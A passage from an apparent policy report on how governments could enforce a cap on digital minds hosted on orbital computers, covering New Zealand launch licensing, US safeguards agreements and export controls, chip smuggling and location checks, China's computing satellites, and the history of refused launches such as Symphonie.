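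Collins had told Hawke's Bay Today that an operator could have thousands of customers who changed often, so it was "unrealistic" to know them all. Officials looked instead at what the satellite could do and how the company controlled its clients. The government also forbade sales of data to anyone on its terrorist or sanctions lists. An orbital data center might rent computing time to just as many customers. A ruling that ministers must look more closely at who uses a satellite would help anyone enforcing a cap. If the court accepted Collins's approach, officials would have to rely on the data center's owner to police its customers.

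### A fifth exclusion, for mind-hosting compute

Cabinet could add a rule against unlicensed mind-hosting compute to its list without changing the Act. The easiest wording would copy the existing entries and exclude payloads "with the intended end use" of running digital minds without a license. But the owner states the intended end use and can load different software after launch. A rule about what the hardware can do would be harder to evade:

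*Payloads able to run a digital mind, unless a recognized authority has certified the computer and its operator accepts inspection of the software after launch.*

Officials would need a threshold for "able to run", such as an amount of processor memory or electric power available for computing. A threshold low enough to cover the single H100 on Starcloud-1 would also cover some satellites that use AI to sort their own images, so their owners would need certificates too. The minister would still have to consider each application on its merits, because a court might overturn a refusal if the minister had treated a Cabinet guideline as binding law.

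The application form would need more changes than the principle. The New Zealand Government's *Outer Space and High-altitude Activities (Licences, Permits, and Authorisations) Regulations 2017* require every applicant to describe the payload's subsystems, capabilities and intended uses. Only the owners of remote-sensing satellites must also describe on-board storage and processing, and say who will receive their data. The owner of an orbital data center with no camera would not have to provide this additional information. The government could fix this with a short amendment extending both requirements to every payload above the computing threshold.

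To apply the rule, an official would want a parts list with the model and number of every processor, and a power budget showing how much electricity each part draws. The power budget would help the official find a spare chip hidden in a communications satellite. An inspector would have to compare both documents with the hardware before the builder closed the satellite. The official would also need to know who could load software, who would rent the computer, and how an inspector could see what was running.

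Nobody can settle the last of these before launch, so the minister would have to use permit conditions, which could require the operator to keep records of running instances and open them to inspectors. The minister may later change or revoke a permit to protect the national interest. Any transfer of the permit, or any deal that gives someone half the votes in the company that holds it, also needs the minister's approval. These powers provide more legal control after launch than the FAA's payload review does, but they would still depend on the operator's compliance.

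Under a 2025 amendment, anyone in New Zealand who operates a ground station to communicate with or track spacecraft now needs an authorization, with exceptions for such uses as households and astronomy. Operators must have a procedure for checking who their customers are. Because the government can physically reach this equipment, officers can disable it. If the minister orders an operator to sell it, the minister can also tell power and internet companies to cut it off. Collins said foreign actors had tried several times to use such infrastructure to harm national security, according to RNZ's *Space infrastructure bill requiring permits passes under urgency* (2025). The rule covers ground stations even when they serve satellites that New Zealand never approved, but the satellites' owners can use ground stations elsewhere.

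More changes are coming. MBIE told the new minister in April 2026 that New Zealand needed the fastest regulatory system it could provide while still managing risks. Inspecting processors to enforce a cap would slow that system down, which would conflict with the government's aim of doubling the value of the space and advanced aviation sectors by 2030.

### The American veto at Mahia

New Zealand does not control its launch site alone. A technology safeguards agreement is a treaty that lets US launch technology be used abroad under conditions set with the United States. New Zealand signed one in 2016. Several clauses of the New Zealand and US governments' *Technology Safeguards Associated with United States Participation in Space Launches* affect payloads:

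- Article III(2)(a) covers satellites from third countries. New Zealand must not let one fly if it belongs to a country under UN Security Council sanctions, or to one whose government either side considers a repeated supporter of terrorism. It must also refuse any that either government finds contrary to its "laws, regulations or policies".
- Article III(2)(e) requires New Zealand to make equivalent agreements with other governments whose companies are substantially involved in the launches.
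- Article III(6) requires the United States to state in writing what each American satellite does, in enough detail for New Zealand to judge whether the launch fits its own laws and policies. Under Article III(7), New Zealand intends to approve those that do.
- Article IV(5) lets the United States suspend or revoke an export license if it suspects a violation. If it revokes one, New Zealand must let the hardware leave.
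- Article VI gives people authorized by the United States control of access to American rockets and satellites around the clock. American officials may inspect them without notice. New Zealand officials may enter for official duties under procedures that both governments agree.
- Article VII(1)(b) forbids opening sealed containers of American equipment in New Zealand, except in agreed circumstances. New Zealand receives a list of the contents.

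The word "policies" in Article III(2)(a) makes it easy for Washington to extend a population cap. If the US government adopted a policy against unlicensed mind-hosting compute, it could block a German or Japanese computer from launching at Mahia without a new American statute. The clause applies only to launches on American rockets, but these include Electron, the only rocket that reaches orbit from New Zealand.

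The agreement makes it harder for New Zealand to check American satellites independently. A New Zealand inspector has the legal power to open and test a payload, but may need American permission to enter the area where it is kept. A truthful list of contents, such as "satellite, processors, batteries", would not show how many minds the processors could run. A side arrangement between the New Zealand and US governments allows police to take custody of imported equipment when an investigation requires it. That would help after a tip from an engineer, but it isn't really a way to inspect every payload.

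New Zealand may still refuse an American satellite that conflicts with its own policies. Refusing would be difficult if the United States objected, because the rocket also needs American export permission and either country can end the agreement with a year's notice. In practice, a cap at Mahia would be strict if both governments wanted it, but New Zealand would struggle to enforce one without American support.

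### Safeguards agreements at other launch sites

The United States has made similar agreements with other countries that want to host American rockets. Brazil signed one in 2019 for its launch center at Alcântara, near the equator. Its congress had declined to ratify an earlier version, which critics considered an insult to Brazilian sovereignty. Australia signed in 2023, and Norway and Sweden in 2025. MBIE observed that New Zealand's agreement was ahead of its time in 2016 but that other countries had since caught up with or overtaken it.

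Unlike the New Zealand agreement, the agreement between the UK and US governments (2020) also covers American satellites on non-American rockets. An American satellite owner who switched from an American rocket to a foreign one at a British site would therefore remain under the safeguards. The UK agreement leaves the British government to designate the controlled areas.

These agreements protect rocket and satellite technology, so American officials would need a policy on digital minds before they could use them to enforce a cap. With that policy, the officials would have considerable influence over several launch sites whose governments had never adopted a cap. But the agreements give the United States no control over a Chinese rocket carrying a Chinese computer, and a country that resented American vetoes might build its own rocket or invite a Chinese company instead.

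### How seven other countries review payloads

Most spacefaring countries check whether a launch threatens their security or breaks a treaty, but fewer ask directly what the satellite is for. Their main laws and policies also contain little about whether a foreign customer must have its own government's approval. That often depends on the launch contract, as it did for Swarm.

| Country | Main rules and who decides | Does the review cover what the payload is for? | Must a foreign customer have approval from its own state? |
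|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Space Industry Act 2018 for launches from Britain; Outer Space Act 1986 for British activities abroad; Civil Aviation Authority | Partly, through national security, treaties and, for launches from Britain, the national interest | Normally expected, but not a simple statutory test |
| France | Space Operations Act 2008; the minister for space, with technical checks by the space agency CNES | Partly, through defense interests and international commitments | No general rule in the act; usually a matter for the contract |
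| India | Indian Space Policy 2023; the regulator IN-SPACe | Partly, through security and the national interest | Left to the contract in Swarm's case; IN-SPACe can now ask |
| Japan | Space Activities Act 2016; the prime minister, through the Cabinet Office | Yes; the satellite's purpose and use must fit Japan's basic space law and not endanger treaties or public safety | No express rule in the act |
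| China | Interim measures of 2002 on civil launches; the defense industry agency SASTIND | Partly, through national security, national interests and foreign policy | No clear public rule |
| Russia | Law on Space Activity 1993; Roscosmos | Partly; the law bans some uses, such as nuclear weapons in orbit | No clear public rule; contracts and agreements between governments matter more |
| Luxembourg | Space Activities Act 2020; the minister for space | Partly; the operator describes the activity, but most tests concern safety, money and insurance | The question does not arise, because Luxembourg has no launch site |

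Japan's rules are the closest to New Zealand's. Japanese officials must consider the purpose of every satellite on a Japanese rocket, so a cap would only require changing which purposes they accept. China and Russia give officials so much discretion that their governments could probably already refuse a mind-hosting satellite or approve one of their own, and outsiders would have trouble learning which they had done.

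The European Commission proposed common rules for the European Union, the EU Space Act, in 2025. In mid-July 2026, Lupi and de Sá e Frade wrote that the Act's content was still uncertain and that the final negotiations between the EU's institutions were yet to come. The Commission's draft would apply from 2030 and covers safety, resilience and environmental sustainability. The Commission did not write it to regulate data centers in space.

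Article 27 of the draft could nevertheless help enforce a cap. Under it, companies that first process data from space could supply that data in the EU only if it came from space objects in the EU's register. If the final definition covers the output of orbital computers, the EU could keep an unregistered data center's results out of its market, wherever the satellite was launched. That would hurt a company that rents out digital workers, but not someone who wanted to run minds in orbit without selling anything.

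### Choosing a lenient state

Ship owners often register their vessels in countries with low taxes and light rules, a practice called using a flag of convenience. Satellite owners could do the same. A company that wanted to run more minds than its own country allowed could move its headquarters to a country without a limit, get a license there and buy a launch elsewhere.

Governments compete for space companies. In its briefing, MBIE warned that launches could move offshore and described regulation as a core part of New Zealand's competitive advantage, since the country can't match larger countries' subsidies. Luxembourg passed a law in 2017 recognizing private ownership of resources mined in space, and used it to attract foreign startups. In 2021 Rwanda filed plans with the International Telecommunication Union for more than 300,000 satellites, linked to a company founded by the American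 entrepreneur Greg Wyler.

It is harder to show that companies move mainly to escape a strict reviewer. Rocket Lab increasingly launches from American sites, where it doesn't need New Zealand's approval, according to RNZ (2024). But its founder, Peter Beck, said the company would launch its larger Neutron rocket from Virginia because Mahia is too small for it and US government customers want to launch from American soil. Swarm booked its Indian rocket before the FCC refused its license. A clearer case is OTRAG, a West German company that went to Zaire in the 1970s to test cheap rockets that it could not easily have tested at home. After foreign governments pressed Zaire to expel it, OTRAG moved to Libya, but it never reached orbit.

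A population cap would give companies a stronger reason to move than any of these had, because it could make their whole business illegal at home, while a slow license delays them by some months.

Launching states are liable for damage, which is usually cited as a reason for even lenient governments to be careful about what they approve. Liability works reasonably well as a check on dangerous satellites. New Zealand's minister, for example, may require a permit holder to buy insurance and cover the government's losses. But a government could require excellent debris plans and collect license fees without ever asking about a satellite's software.

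Laws that apply to owners even when they operate abroad are a better defense. Sea Launch, a company registered in the Cayman Islands, launched rockets from a Liberian-flagged floating platform between 1999 and 2014. The FAA still licensed its launches for years because Boeing owned a large share. New Zealand's overseas permits work on the same principle, but they apply to companies formed under New Zealand law, not to every foreign company a New Zealander owns.

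A cap would also be easier to enforce on satellites than on ships, because a ship can sail from almost any port, while a satellite with a lenient home state still needs a rocket from one of the few countries that can reach orbit. If all those countries required a certificate for mind-hosting compute, the lenient state could still license a satellite, but its customers could not launch it without the certificate.

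Regulators would have to be careful about which countries' certificates they accepted. New Zealand's minister may treat a foreign license as meeting some or all of the tests for a permit, and MBIE says recognizing FAA launch licenses let Rocket Lab operate there without the government having to build the same technical expertise. Applicants who rely on a foreign license must still describe their payload's intended uses. If the minister also accepted foreign certificates for digital minds, the cap at Mahia would be only as strict as the rules of the most lenient country whose certificates were accepted.

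## American export controls on satellites and AI chips

American export controls can apply to some satellite owners even when they launch from a lenient country. An export control is a law that requires permission to send listed goods or technology to another country or to a foreign person. The American controls on satellites still apply to a part after a foreign company builds it into its own satellite, and since the 1990s the United States has used them to keep satellites off Chinese rockets. But Congress designed these controls to keep technology away from foreign countries, and orbit is not a foreign country, so they do little about a computer launched from Florida.

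### How the ban on Chinese rockets came about

The Reagan administration decided in 1988 to let China launch American-built satellites. After the Tiananmen Square crackdown the next year, the United States suspended these exports, but the president could waive the suspension for a particular export if he found it to be in the national interest. Kan's report for Congress, *China* (2003), counts 13 waivers for 20 satellite projects between 1989 and 1998.

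Between 1992 and 1996, three Chinese rockets exploded with American-built satellites on board. Hughes had built the first two satellites and Loral the third. Insurers would not cover more launches without an outside explanation, so the two companies helped investigate. After the 1996 explosion, a review committee chaired by a Loral vice president met in Palo Alto and then in Beijing, interviewed more than 100 Chinese engineers and technicians, and produced over 200 pages of data and analysis. Loral admitted that the committee had given its report to the Chinese side before consulting the State Department.

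This help worried the US government because China's Long March rockets share boosters with its long-range missiles. A classified 1997 Pentagon assessment reportedly concluded that Loral and Hughes had harmed national security, while the CIA saw no proliferation concerns at the time. Both companies denied breaking the law. Loral settled for $20 million in 2002, and Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled for $32 million in 2003.

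Although most of the trouble concerned advice about rockets, Congress responded by tightening control of satellites. In 1996 the Clinton administration had moved commercial satellites off the US Munitions List, which the State Department administers under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). It put them on the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods, which have both civil and military uses. An October 1998 law returned them to the munitions list, effective March 15, 1999.

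The ban was already law when a House committee under the Republican Christopher Cox approved its classified report in December 1998, though accounts of the ban often begin with that report. The committee released a public version in May 1999. The Cox report concluded that China had been acquiring American technology for at least 20 years, harming US security, and that Hughes and Loral had helped to improve Chinese missiles.

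China had been winning Western customers before this. Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, counts nine satellites that it launched under munitions controls up to 1996, and seven launches for the satellite phone company Iridium in the late 1990s. Kan's figures for commercial launches show the business disappearing:

| Commercial launches by | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
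| China | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| United States | 22 | 15 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| All other countries | 14 | 23 | 28 | 13 | 19 |

The munitions list was one of several causes. The telecommunications boom collapsed in the same years, and from September 2001 separate sanctions over Chinese missile exports also blocked satellite licenses. But no president had issued a waiver since February 1998, and without one an American satellite could not go to China even in a strong market.

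The ban did not make China's rockets worse. Kan reports 28 successful Chinese launches in a row after 1996, most of them for Chinese customers. China lost foreign business but could still launch whatever it wanted for itself, and anyone enforcing a population cap would have to deal with those launches too.

### One American part in a foreign satellite

American export controls extend to foreign satellites with American parts, because a ban on American satellites alone would have been easy to avoid by buying a European one. The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) found that no other country controlled the re-export of foreign satellites in this way. Some countries let their parts go anywhere after supplying them to other governments' satellite builders.

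Most dual-use goods made abroad fall under American export controls only if controlled American parts make up more than a certain share of their value, often 25 percent. Lawyers call this threshold *de minimis*. For satellites going to China, the threshold is zero, so a single controlled part worth $5,000 in a $200 million European satellite is enough to require an American license, which the US government's policy is to refuse. Under a 25 percent threshold, the same satellite could contain $50 million of controlled American parts and go to China without a license.

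The zero threshold was a condition of a reform that loosened nearly everything else. The two departments concluded in 2012 that ordinary communications satellites and less capable imaging satellites no longer belonged on the munitions list. Congress then let the president move them back to the Commerce list, but only if nobody exported them, directly or indirectly, to China, North Korea or a state sponsor of terrorism. According to Inside Defense's *Satellite Controls*, the law also forbids launching them from those countries or on rockets that those governments own. The president can waive the ban case by case in the national interest, after notifying Congress.

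The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, put this into practice in its *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2014). One commenter asked for a 25 percent threshold for China. The bureau refused, saying that the law did not allow it and that it would have refused even if the law had. Another commenter complained that commercial satellite parts would face a stricter policy than some military goods, for which officials considered applications case by case. The bureau answered that Congress required the stricter policy.

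In its reply to a third question, the most useful one for anyone designing a cap, the bureau explains that its rules treat both the country where a satellite is launched and the country that will control it afterward as countries of destination. If a French company owns a satellite, operates it from France and sells its services only to French customers, the satellite still counts as an export to China if it contains one controlled American part and flies on a Long March rocket.

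A government could apply the same idea to computers. If Congress set a zero threshold for American AI chips in satellites and adopted a policy of refusing launches from any country outside the cap, a German company with American chips could not lawfully use such a country's rocket, even if Germany passed no law of its own. The control would work as long as satellite builders needed American chips and somebody checked what was inside the satellites.

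### Thales Alenia's "ITAR-free" satellites

Alcatel Space, a French company that later became part of the French-Italian company Thales Alenia Space, tried to design satellites that avoided the munitions list. It began marketing them as "ITAR-free" in 2002. The label meant that a satellite contained no American parts on the list, but it could still contain American parts that their suppliers classified as commercial or dual-use.

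The first of these satellites flew on a Chinese rocket on April 12, 2005, according to Hoffner. About seven had flown by the end of 2012, including W3C, built for the European operator Eutelsat and launched on a Long March 3B in October 2011. So the ban kept Western-built satellites off Chinese rockets almost completely for about five years, and partly for another seven or eight.

The State Department began investigating Thales Alenia in 2008. It sought design details, and the company invoked a French blocking statute, which limits what companies may tell foreign authorities, according to Export Law Blog's *U.S. Threatens Thales Alenia Space over “ITAR-Free” Satellite*. The blog A Curious Guy (2012) reports that American officials suspected the company's satellites were based on earlier models with American parts or know-how. Thales Alenia accused the State Department of adding trivial components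 to the munitions list to stop sales to China.

In August 2013 Thales Alenia reversed its position and said that since about 2000 some of its American suppliers had labeled parts as commercial or dual-use when they belonged on the munitions list. SpaceNews had already reported that the company was giving up the product line. The State Department found that the American suppliers were responsible for any violations and that the company's compliance program was effective.

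This outcome is somewhat encouraging for a population cap. One of Europe's largest satellite builders spent a decade selling satellites marketed as free of American munitions parts, but all of them contained such parts. The suppliers were also within reach of American law, and Hoffner notes that the government fined at least one of them, Aeroflex of New York.

The timing is much less encouraging, because more than eight years passed between the first launch and the company's admission. Thales Alenia had relied on its suppliers' classifications, much as SpaceIL relied on the supplier of its lunar archive, so it repeatedly launched forbidden parts in good faith. In its statement, the company mentioned no consequences for the satellites already in orbit. If they had been hosting minds, those minds could have run throughout the investigation and for years afterward.

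### What the ban cost American companies

American satellite makers said the munitions list was driving their customers to Europe. According to trade association figures in Kan's report, their share of orders for large communications satellites fell from 76 percent in 1997 to 45 percent in 2000. Their orders fell from 19 to 13, while other manufacturers' orders rose from about 6 to about 16. Their share of worldwide satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63 percent in 1996–1998 to 41 percent in 2002–2005. The Space Review reported that Alcatel's market share doubled to more than 20 percent between 1998 and 2004.

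In a 2007 study led by the Air Force Research Laboratory, companies estimated that licensing problems had cost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales over four years. In a later government survey, 257 respondents said the controls had encouraged foreign companies to design out American space products or avoid buying them.

Hoffner, who describes both surveys, thinks people have exaggerated the effect. The American share of revenue was back up to 69 percent in 2013, when commercial satellites were still on the munitions list. The statistics also count a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, often three or more years after the sale, so much of the good result for 1996–1998 came from sales made under an earlier period of munitions control. The telecommunications crash hurt American companies at about the same time as the new rules. In 2001, the State Department blamed stronger competition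 and technical faults in American satellites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*.

The recovery to 69 percent suggests that the controls did no lasting damage. They probably reduced sales for some years, but much of that loss came from requiring munitions licenses for customers in friendly countries, which had little to do with China. The 2014 reform removed much of this burden and kept the China ban. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations* (2024) loosened the rules for allies again. A cap that used export controls would benefit from a similar arrangement, with light rules for countries that have joined the cap and a near-total ban for the rest.

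But strict controls can deprive the United States of information as well as sales. The Defense and State Departments warned in 2012 that if foreign builders stop buying American parts, the United States learns less about what other countries are putting into space. Officials learn who wants an AI chip and why from each license application. A builder that switched to Chinese chips to avoid the paperwork would also stop telling them what it was building.

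### A launch is not an export

None of these controls applies to the launch itself. Under section 50919(f) of Title 51 of the U.S. Code, *National and Commercial Space Programs*, a launched payload "is not, because of the launch or reentry, an export or import" for the purposes of export control laws. The only exception is for payloads launched under the procedures for foreign trade zones, where companies can hold imported goods without paying customs duty. These payloads count as exports only "with regard to customs entry", so the exception affects duty but does not create a need for an export license.

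A version of the rule from before 1998 already said that launching a payload did not make it an export. This was sensible when Congress wrote it, because a satellite on its way to orbit isn't going to a foreign country and no foreigner receives it. Ground Based Space Matters' *ITAR and the FAA's Exclusive Licensing Jurisdiction* (2020) uses the section to argue that launch companies need only the FAA's license for the launch itself, not State Department authorization. The Commerce Department's regulations contain a matching exemption, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers* (2025).

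How much control the United States has over a computer in orbit therefore depends on how it got there and who owns it now:

| Case | Is it an export under American rules? | What an enforcer of a cap could use |
|---|---|---|
| An American company launches an American chip from Florida | No | The FAA's payload review and the FCC's radio license |
| The company ships the same chip to a launch site abroad | Yes, to the country of launch and the country that will control the satellite | An export license, which the government refuses for satellites going to China |
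| An American owner sells a satellite already in orbit to a foreigner | Usually only if the buyer is from a country under a US arms embargo | An export license for those buyers, and little for others |
| A foreign company launches a foreign chip on a foreign rocket | No, unless the chip depends on controlled American technology | The law of the countries involved |

In the first case, no export would take place, so an export official could not refuse one, even knowing that the satellite would host ten thousand unlicensed minds. The decision would fall to the FAA, which also has no clear ground for refusal.

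The controls are strongest in the second case, and the government has closed some of the obvious ways around them. One would be to launch from a ship, as Sea Launch did, to avoid naming a country. Under the rules of October 2024, sending a satellite to a platform in international waters counts as an export to the country that owns or controls the platform, or on whose behalf it operates, according to *Commerce and State Modernize US Space Related Export Controls* (2024). For friendly launch sites such as Mahia, a technology safeguards agreement adds conditions to the export license.

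Selling a satellite already in orbit has become easier. In 2014 the Bureau of Industry and Security said that moving a satellite's registration or operational control from a resident of one country to a resident of another counted as a re-export. The bureau's current definition, in *Export* (2025), dates from 2016 and is narrower. For most satellites, an American owner who transfers registration, control or ownership is exporting only if the buyer is in, or a national of, a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. For satellites that service or assemble other spacecraft, a transfer to a buyer from any foreign country is an export.

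An owner could combine the first case with the third. An American company launches a satellite full of AI chips from Florida, then a month later sells it to a company in a friendly country that has no cap. Neither step is an export, so the buyer gets an orbital data center with American chips without anyone needing an export license. The FCC would probably have to approve the transfer of the radio license, but it would examine the buyer as a radio operator. Renting would be simpler, since the definition covers a change of registration, control or ownership and doesn't mention selling computing time.

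The bureau doesn't count sending unclassified software as an export if the software is encrypted end to end, the encryption meets certain standards, and nobody intentionally stores the software in an arms-embargoed country. An American owner who launched an empty computer, sent it an encrypted digital mind by radio and kept the key might never make an export in the legal sense.

Congress could close the gap by adding an exception to section 50919(f) for computers that host minds, but it would then have to decide which country to treat as the computer's destination. The state of registry would be a natural choice. A domestic certificate that the FAA had to check before launch would be simpler, and would also cover American owners who never planned to sell. Export law would work better for sales in orbit, because the FAA's review is over by then.

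### AI chips and the rules for where they go

A satellite builder abroad still has to get the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China on October 7, 2022, and tightened the restrictions a year later. The rules cover chips that factories in Taiwan make with American technology, so an Nvidia chip can be subject to them even if it has never been in the United States.

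The export controls also depend on who owns the buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security later extended some limits to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, wherever the company itself is located. This approach would suit hardware in orbit, because a satellite has no fixed location but its owner has a headquarters.

The chip rules have been much less stable than the satellite ban. The Biden administration announced a worldwide licensing system in January 2025, and the Trump administration abandoned it that May. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began to consider, case by case, sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a more capable relative of the H100. Satellites and their specially designed parts remained under a policy of refusal written into law. A cap that depended on chip controls would need the same legal protection from policy changes.

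The two sets of rules are also inconsistent. The satellite controls cover spacecraft and parts "specially designed" for them. The H100 on Starcloud-1 was an ordinary data center chip, but Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) reports that Nvidia has since announced a module made for space, the Space-1 Vera Rubin. The satellite ban might cover that module, while an ordinary chip doing the same work would fall under the looser chip rules.

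Officials have written almost nothing about AI chips in orbit. The Disruptive Competition Project's *Space-based Data Centers*, a post on a technology industry blog, notes that the United States has no specific rules for AI data centers in space. American officials and companies generally assume that the rules for an activity on the ground also apply to the same activity in orbit, though many of those rules would be impractical there. The Commerce Department's general export rules mention space mainly to exempt launches.

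That exemption may be broader than intended. It covers launching any "item into space" and doesn't specify the country of launch. If a Chinese company lawfully imported an H200 for a data center in Shanghai and later launched it from Jiuquan, the launch would not, on this wording, be a re-export or a transfer. The company might still violate the terms of the original license, so officials who approve such sales could add a condition that the chips must stay on the ground.

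Joseph Yaffe, a lawyer and executive at the orbital computing company Aetherflux, wants clearer rules for a different reason. In Bloomberg Law's *‘Digital Flag State’ Rule Would Give Space Law a Regulatory Boost* (2026), he writes that a cautious lawyer could not rule out that data on an American satellite is "exported" whenever the satellite passes over another country. He proposes that regulators treat an American-licensed satellite as American soil for export control and data privacy if its operator can prove that nobody has tampered with the hardware. This would benefit his company, but it might also help enforce a cap on digital minds, because a computer that counts as American soil would be hard to place outside an American limit.

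### Smuggled chips and chips that report their location

Smugglers have already moved far more AI chips than a small population of minds would need. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that they took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If comparable to the H100, that many chips could run 140,000 minds by the speed count used for Starmind, or 112 by the memory count.

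In December 2025, the Justice Department announced a case about a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Its members had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. Because labels can be faked this way, an inspector looking for mind-hosting compute in a satellite would also need to examine the hardware itself.

One proposed remedy is to verify chips' locations remotely. A trusted server sends a chip a message that only that chip can respond to correctly, and measures how long the response takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a response within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require export-controlled chips to include a way to verify their location. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had built location software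 that customers could choose to install.

Its supporters wanted to tell which country a chip was in, but the method could also be good at finding chips in orbit. A satellite at an altitude of 600 kilometers crosses the sky in about 13 minutes. If it answered a ground station directly, the round trip would take about 19 milliseconds at the horizon, fall to 4 as the satellite passed overhead, and rise to 19 again. A chip on the ground would not produce that pattern. Relaying the answer through other satellites would make the pattern less clear, though the delays would probably still vary more than they do on the ground.

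An owner with something to hide would stop the chip from answering location checks, which is easy if the computer communicates only through its owner's antenna. The government would then know that a chip was missing but not where it was. If the law required owners to register the chips they launched and account for any that stopped responding, investigators would at least have a list of missing chips to start from. Location checks can't show what a chip is running, so they would help the government count the chips that could host minds, but not the minds themselves.

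The companies that run data centers may be easier to control than chips. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 data center projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of these projects, which accounted for 48 percent of the total investment. The US government can still give orders to those companies after the chips have left the country. The figures rely on public reports and include planned projects, and more than a third of the investment has no known operator.

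The same power would apply to an American company that ran a satellite registered in another country. It would partly close the gap for sales in orbit, but only if the foreign buyer hired an American company to run the satellite. A buyer who wanted to avoid a cap would presumably hire a non-American operator.

### China's own computing satellites

China already has orbital computers that American export controls may not reach. Forethought reports that China's Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 working satellites and has run Qwen3, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in orbit. A Chinese rocket launched the satellites in May 2025. If their processors are also Chinese, the United States has no American part, license or supplier to act against. If some of the chips are American, the U.S. government could punish whoever supplied them, but the satellites would keep working.

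The constellation is still small. Its developers, the company ADA Space and the research institute Zhejiang Lab, say the 12 satellites have a combined speed of 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and 30 terabytes of storage. That speed equals about five human brains on Carlsmith's central estimate, and probably fewer in practice, since makers of such hardware tend to count very simple operations. The storage is less than a third of what one emulated brain would need at a byte per synapse. The developers plan 2,800 satellites with a combined speed 200 times the present one, enough for about a thousand minds by the same generous count.

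China's rockets will limit its growth in orbit for some years. According to Forethought, the Long March 9, a planned rocket that could lift 150 tonnes, is not due to fly until sometime between 2030 and 2033. American chip controls may slow China further if its own chips remain less efficient, because each mind would then need more power and weight. Neither delay would stop China from putting a few minds in orbit, or prevent a larger number for long. A cap would cover Chinese chips on Chinese rockets only if the Chinese government agreed to it.

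The United States might offer to lift its launch ban in return for a Chinese promise about digital minds, and it has tried a similar bargain before. In November 2000 China promised not to help other countries build missiles able to carry nuclear weapons, and the Clinton administration agreed to resume processing licenses for satellite exports to China. Less than ten months later, the Bush administration decided that a Chinese company had sold missile technology to Pakistan and imposed sanctions that blocked the licenses again. China now makes over 90 launches a year, most of them for its own satellites, so it needs foreign customers less than it did then. A promise about digital minds would also be harder to check, because it would concern software inside Chinese satellites, while American officials could check the missile promise by watching what arrived in Pakistan.

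## Customers refused a launch, from Symphonie to OneWeb

Export controls limit which rockets a satellite may use, but an owner who loses one rocket can look for another. Since the 1960s, governments have refused several satellite owners a launch, or offered one only on terms the owners disliked. These cases are rough natural experiments in how long a refusal keeps hardware on the ground.

Most of the refusals people remember are ones that somebody fought. An owner who quietly gave up would have left little trace, so the record probably makes refusals look less effective than they are.

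### Symphonie and the decision to build Ariane

In the 1960s the United States dominated Intelsat, the international organization for satellite communications. Comsat, an American company, managed it and started with 61 percent of the investment, which also determined its share of the votes. In September 1965 President Johnson approved a directive against American help that would significantly encourage other countries' communications satellite systems. France and West Germany still agreed in 1967 to build a communications satellite, Symphonie, and the next year they asked NASA to sell them two launches.

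NASA replied in October 1968 that it would launch Symphonie if both sides could agree on "the experimental character of the project". *Europeanization of Space* (Venditti, 2019) explains that this condition ruled out regular commercial or government traffic. Symphonie's managers took the reply as a refusal to launch any European satellite that might earn money. They turned to Europa II, a rocket that several European governments were developing together, but it exploded soon after launch in November 1971, and the governments canceled it in 1973. The Soviet Union did not object to launching Symphonie but could not do it before 1976.

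France and West Germany therefore accepted NASA's terms in June 1974. American rockets launched the two Symphonie satellites in December 1974 and August 1975, under a contract that allowed only experimental and humanitarian uses, according to Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie*.

Symphonie flew more than four years after its planned date of 1970. NASA's conditional offer had been open since 1968, so much of the delay was due to Europe's own rocket. The condition worked as a control on what one satellite did in orbit. But the satellite's owners were two allied governments that wanted more American launches, which made them easier to hold to a promise than most customers.

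The condition is better known for its effect on Europe. *The genesis of Ariane 1*, a history by the rocket maker ArianeGroup, says the United States prompted Europe to develop the Ariane rocket by refusing to launch Symphonie without a "draconian non-compete clause". André Lebeau, a former president of the French space agency, thought nobody could have won approval for Ariane if the United States had sold the two launches unconditionally.

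Historians give the condition a smaller role in the decision to build Ariane. Venditti treats it as a strong motive, but also stresses the failure of Europa II, which forced governments to decide what they wanted, and the economic and political crises of the early 1970s, which weakened their trust in the United States. Ministers from ten countries approved Ariane on July 31, 1973, almost five years after NASA's reply, and several of them needed persuading. Britain had long thought American rockets cheaper, and West Germany had lost enthusiasm for a European rocket after Europa II failed. In the same deal, West Germany got Spacelab, a laboratory to fly on the Space Shuttle, and Britain got a maritime communications satellite. The French engineers also helped win support by deliberately keeping the rocket's design simple.

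American officials had hoped that Europe would stop developing a rocket and spend the money on joining NASA's post-Apollo program, according to an internal State Department document. *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rogers to President Nixon* reported that European governments wanted guaranteed launches for their communications satellites in return. In October 1970 the United States seemed to offer to launch a European satellite unless two thirds of Intelsat's members opposed it, but four months later it required two thirds to approve.

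A firm American guarantee to launch European satellites might have made Ariane look pointless. Europe's space research organization had agreed to prefer a European rocket only if it cost at most 25 percent more than a foreign one, but it dropped that limit for any satellite the United States refused to launch. If governments enforced a population cap by refusing to launch mind-hosting compute, they should promise to launch nearly everything else, so that fewer countries would feel they needed their own rocket.

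Ariane first flew on December 24, 1979, eleven years after NASA's reply. Intelsat, whose business the American condition had protected, was one of its early customers. The man who proposed the company that sells Ariane launches recalls in Via Satellite (2026) that an Intelsat order in 1977 made his plan more credible. By the mid-1990s, Ariane had most of the world's commercial launch market.

### OTRAG, the refusal that held

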